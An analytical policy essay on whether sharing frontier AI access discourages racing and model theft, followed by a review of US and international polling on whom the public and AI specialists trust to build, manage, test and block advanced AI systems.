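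The AI summits have led to some funding. At the Paris summit in February 2025, governments, foundations and companies launched Current AI with an initial $400 million to fund AI in the public interest. A year later, at the summit in New Delhi, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for a global fund of $3 billion. By Microsoft's estimate, nearly four billion people lack the basics for using AI, so the fund would provide about 75 cents per person. Anthropic's share sales in November 2026 raised about forty times the amount Guterres proposed. None of these initiatives buys frontier AI for poorer countries on the scale at which Gavi buys vaccines.

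### Does sharing discourage racing and theft?

Ho and colleagues suggest, "more speculatively", that access could reward countries for joining a safety regime. A country with reliable access would also have less to gain from building a rival system or stealing one. In simple terms, it should accept the offer if

k × B > p × V − C

where *B* is the value of shared access and *k* the chance that the supplier keeps its promise. *V* is the value of having a frontier model of its own, *p* the chance of succeeding and *C* the cost of trying.

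For most poor countries, *p* is close to zero because they would not have raced anyway. Sharing access with them may be fair or useful, but it won't reduce racing. For China, *V* includes military security and freedom from American pressure, which a subscription cannot provide. The offer is most likely to change decisions in countries between these extremes, such as France, Japan, South Korea or India, which could plausibly join a frontier project but would find it very expensive.

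A country's decision depends heavily on how much it trusts the supplier. With invented values of *B* = 10, *V* = 40, *p* = 0.5 and *C* = 12, building is worth 8. If the country thinks the supplier is 90% likely to keep its word, access is worth 9 and it accepts. At 60%, access is worth 6 and it builds. An event like the June 2026 cut-off can therefore undo the effect of a generous offer, even if it lasts only two weeks.

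Nuclear history offers the closest test, with mixed results. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states that give up nuclear weapons are promised help with civilian nuclear power. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann found in 2009 that countries receiving civilian nuclear assistance were more likely to start weapons programmes. India, which never joined the treaty, made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Nicholas Miller argued in 2017 that nuclear energy programmes rarely lead to weapons, partly because a country that relies on foreign fuel and equipment has more to lose from sanctions. In Miller's account, the bargain holds because recipients depend on their suppliers, which reassures the suppliers but is also what recipients fear.

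There is little evidence about AI itself. European countries use American models heavily and are still paying for their own laboratory and data centres, so access hasn't stopped them wanting to build. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities. Anthropic refuses to serve China, but lawful access would have given the developers the same answers to train on with less trouble, so the case doesn't show that exclusion drove them to cheat. Hosted access reduces the motive to steal a model's weights, but it also supplies the outputs needed for distillation.

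The risk of helping a rival catch up is therefore real, but it depends on what is shared. A tutoring service for schools gives a foreign developer very little help, particularly if the supplier limits unusually heavy use. Large numbers of chips, or the methods for training a frontier model, would help it far more. The risk of dependence also varies with how recipients use the AI. A school that loses its AI tutor can go back to textbooks, but a power company or tax office that has reorganised its work around one foreign model may need more than a week to go back to its old methods. Such users have the best case for a second supplier, a local copy of an older model, and a contract that guarantees notice before access ends, though no contract can bind a supplier whose own government orders it to stop.

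## Whom the public and experts trust to build and manage AI

A project to build advanced AI would have to survive elections, budget votes and changes of government. If most people reject the body in charge, politicians can win votes by dismantling it. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, argue that people may resist even technically sound rules when they distrust the institution behind them. Genetically modified food is a precedent. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, cite research that links opposition in rich countries to distrust of the companies and regulators involved.

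The same example shows why consent is a poor test of safety. Scientists agreed that the food was safe to eat, but only 19% of Americans thought scientists understood its health effects very well. People could also make the opposite mistake and trust a developer whose system is dangerous.

### Building AI and managing it

Zhang and Dafoe surveyed 2,000 US adults through the polling company YouGov on 6–14 June 2018. They asked how much confidence people had in various bodies to "develop AI" in the public's best interests. A separate question asked about confidence in them to "manage the development and use of AI". For each question, respondents rated five bodies chosen at random. The full results from the Centre for the Governance of AI (2019), the Oxford research centre that ran the survey, give these shares with "a great deal" or "a fair amount" of confidence:

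| Body | To develop AI | To manage AI |
|---|---|---|
| University researchers | 50% | Not asked |
| US military | 49% | Not asked |
| Technology companies | 44% | 42% |
| Microsoft | 44% | 38% |
| An international research organisation, such as CERN | 41% | 37% |
| Google | 39% | 33% |
| US government ("civilian" for developing, "federal" for managing) | 30% | 27% |
| NATO | 30% | Not asked |
| United Nations | Not asked | 29% |
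| Facebook | 19% | 21% |

Seven bodies appeared under the same name in both questions. All except Facebook scored about three to six points lower as managers than as developers. Each figure is based on roughly 600 to 800 answers, so a gap of less than about five points for any one body could be due to chance.

The differences between bodies are much larger. Americans had far more confidence in their military than in their civilian government to develop AI, so a Pentagon project might have started with more goodwill than one under a new civilian agency. But nobody asked respondents whether the military should manage AI, which could include deciding who may use it. The result therefore gives little support to military control of a finished system.

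Some of the survey's labels are also out of date. It used OpenAI as its example of a non-profit AI research organisation, a type of body that 40% trusted to develop AI.

Distrust led people to oppose genetically modified food but not AI. In 2018, 41% of respondents supported developing AI and 22% opposed it, and their confidence in companies, US government bodies or international bodies did not predict which side they took. This weakens the argument that an unpopular developer is bound to fail. But AI was less familiar then, and people may connect the technology with its owners more readily now that about half of US adults use chatbots.

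### Distrust of companies and government

Sargent and colleagues at the think tank RAND asked 2,000 US adults in March and April 2025 whom they "would trust most to manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems. Respondents could choose the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public–private partnership, a multinational partnership, no oversight, or none of the above. "None of the above" was the most common answer. Among people who chose an arrangement, the two partnerships were the most popular.

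The researchers treat "none of the above" as having no opinion, but some people who chose it may have distrusted every option. The list also left out scientists and the military, the most trusted developers in 2018. The term "partnership" is broad enough to cover both Aschenbrenner's joint venture between AI laboratories and the government and MacAskill's treaty, under which the United States would own 52% of the project. The answers show that people like the idea of sharing control, but not how much control they think the United States should give up.

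On a ten-point scale, 72% of respondents rated the importance of US leadership in AI at six or more, and 72% rated their concern about Chinese leadership at six or more. People who worried more about China were more likely to choose the US government or private firms, while people who cared more about monitoring AI were more likely to choose a multinational partnership. An international project could therefore lose support if its opponents persuaded the public that it would help China catch up.

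More recent polls show little confidence in either the government or AI companies. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 US adults on 17–23 February 2026. According to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026), 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or none in companies to develop and use it responsibly. In September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 74% of US adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) found that every institution on its list had a negative score, meaning that Americans distrusted it more than they trusted it. Only respondents themselves, their families and their friends had positive scores.

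Distrust of the government partly depends on who runs it. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports a reversal between the parties on whether Washington can regulate AI. Some respondents are probably judging the Trump administration rather than government in general. Support for a national AI project might therefore stay roughly level over the years while its supporters and opponents changed places. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that few Americans think either party handles AI better than the other, so neither would give such a project much of an advantage. In the same October poll, by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI.

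People seem to trust scientists more, though recent evidence is limited. The marketing site Echo Group reports a 2025 poll by the Cicero Institute, a think tank, in which 38% of respondents chose scientists and researchers as the group they most trusted to develop AI and 6% chose the government. This second-hand account omits the sample and the full wording, but the result fits the 2018 ranking. Universities cannot pay for frontier training runs, so the scientists people trust most would need a government or a company to fund them. A publicly funded laboratory such as Europe's EFAI comes closer to what these respondents want than any current frontier developer does.

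Some survey questions don't distinguish distrust of a developer from fear of the technology. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that over half of US voters oppose companies building superintelligent AI. Some of these voters might accept a public project, while others would want nobody to build it.

### Trust outside the United States

Trust in governments to regulate AI differs widely between regions. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), drawing on surveys in more than 30 countries between 2024 and 2026, finds that people in Southeast Asia trust their own governments most to regulate AI. North Americans and Europeans are more sceptical. Five of the nine founding countries in MacAskill's proposed coalition are in those two regions, so their governments might struggle to win support for the project at home, even though they are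 democracies.

British polling also casts doubt on the appeal of public–private partnerships. According to TechRound, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found that 84% of respondents feared the government would put partnerships with large technology companies ahead of the public interest when making AI rules. Americans who chose a partnership in the RAND survey may have imagined the government restraining the companies, but the same partnership could also let the companies influence the government, as the British respondents feared.

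People also distinguish between how capable a country is and how far they trust it. The London consultancy Public First surveyed more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* reports that clear majorities in 11 of them thought China was ahead of the United States in AI, but China was not the most trusted. Winning the race would therefore not be enough to earn other countries' consent. The poll also shows that public opinion can be wrong, because American companies still make the strongest models.

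Good evidence on whom people in China trust to build AI is scarce. Even a large survey there would be hard to interpret, since respondents may not feel free to criticise their government.

### Where specialists disagree with the public

AI researchers who answered questions similar to those in the 2018 survey ranked institutions quite differently from the American public, which had placed its own military near the top and the United Nations near the bottom. The 524 researchers, who had all published at the leading machine learning conferences, had high trust in scientific and international organisations, moderate trust in most Western technology companies and low trust in national militaries.

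*Cool Projects or Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine*, a survey by Georgetown University's research centre CSET, found a similar divide over the military among AI professionals in the United States. Only a minority trusted the US government or military to develop AI in the public interest. They trusted the military as a developer less than the public did, but trusted the government in general more. Just over half had worked for an employer with Defense Department contracts, so lack of contact doesn't explain their doubts well.

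The professionals considered their own employers and academia the most trustworthy developers. They know more than the public about how these organisations work, but people who distrust an employer are more likely to leave, and those who stay have salaries and reputations at stake. Their confidence is therefore weak evidence that companies deserve the public's trust. Both surveys of specialists predate the disputes of 2026, so some respondents may have changed their minds.

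A national project that relied on the military's popularity could have trouble recruiting the people it needed. An international laboratory might attract researchers more easily but struggle to win votes in Congress. Public statements by specialists can't establish how common a view is in their field. For example, people chose whether to sign the Center for AI Safety's statement about Anthropic, so the number of signatories doesn't measure what share of the field agrees.

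### Who should be able to stop a release

Americans agree much more about testing and blocking models than about who should build them. Verasight, which produced *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), is a polling company. The Hill's *Majority of Republicans support mandatory AI testing* (2026) reports a survey by Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI rules. The AI Policy Institute, which produced *The AI Safety Majority*, also campaigns for them.

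| Poll | Respondents and date | Proposal | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight | 1,690 US adults, 18–19 June 2026 | Independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment | 89% |
| Verasight | The same | Federal power to block a system "if it is found to pose a risk" | 80% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | US adults, September 2026 | Independent safety standards, even if they slow development | 86% |
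| AI Policy Institute | 1,007 likely US voters, 2026 | No smarter-than-human AI until companies show they can control it | 82% |
| The Hill | US Republican voters, May 2026 | Mandatory security testing, instead of voluntary testing or none | 71% |

The campaign groups' results are no higher than the two pollsters', so sponsorship probably doesn't explain the large majorities. Support also remained high after the University of Maryland presented respondents with arguments for and against regulating AI programs that make decisions, including the argument that companies can respond to risks faster than the government can. Afterwards, 79% favoured a government test before anyone could put such programs into use, including 84% of Republicans and 81% of Democrats.

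Verasight's poll began six days after the US government forced Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. Many of the people who would allow such a step must also doubt that the government can regulate well. If the Verasight and Pew results both describe US adults in general, the share holding both views is at least

80% + 67% − 100% = 47%

The two surveys used different samples and were taken four months apart, so this is only a rough minimum. These views don't necessarily conflict, because someone might want a clumsy official to be able to stop a dangerous release but not to run the laboratory.

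In a May 2025 poll by FIRE (2025), an American free-speech group, 69% of respondents were at least moderately concerned that the government might use AI rules to silence criticism of elected officials.

None of the proposals in the table distinguishes between forms of release, so a respondent who wants the government to block a risky "system" might be thinking of a hosted model or of open weights. The proposals also don't specify how serious a risk must be or who decides that it exists. These results therefore can't show that the public opposes open weights or wants officials to choose a model's first customers, as they did for GPT-5.6.

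### What happens when a question names a cost

Fathom's *AI Governance*, a survey by a nonprofit that works on AI policy, shows how much answers can depend on whether a question states a trade-off. When the question mentioned none, 83% of Americans supported slowing AGI development until people understood the risks better. When respondents had to choose between international coordination on AGI and the United States keeping full control of its AI development, only 49% chose coordination and 41% chose control.

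This is an imperfect test of wording because the United States could slow down without coordinating with other countries. If the same people answered both questions, at least 24% of respondents (83 + 41 − 100) supported a slowdown and also wanted the country to keep full control. However, Fathom reports that support for coordination drops sharply when the question makes the loss of US control explicit. A politician could cite the larger figure as support for a treaty, and an opponent could cite the smaller one as evidence that the country is divided.

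The 2018 survey also found similar support for two policies that can seem opposed. About half of the respondents who saw no extra arguments agreed that the United States should invest more in military AI, even if this made an arms race with China worse. About half of this group also agreed that the country should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some American advantages. Across the whole sample, agreement with one statement was almost unrelated to agreement with the other (the correlation was −0.05).

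Quinnipiac's question about safety standards mentioned slower development, and 86% still supported them. But people can easily accept slower development when they aren't told what would be delayed. Respondents didn't have to choose between a safety review and earlier access to a new medicine, or say whether they would give up a model they used at work. The October AP-NORC poll similarly let people call several goals important without choosing between them. About eight in ten said keeping AI under human control was important, and slightly under half said the same about competing with China.

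A more useful survey question would specify the institution, its power and the tradeoff. For example, pollsters could ask whether people would let a Commerce Department agency delay the release of an American model for three months if a Chinese company could publish an equally capable one in the meantime.
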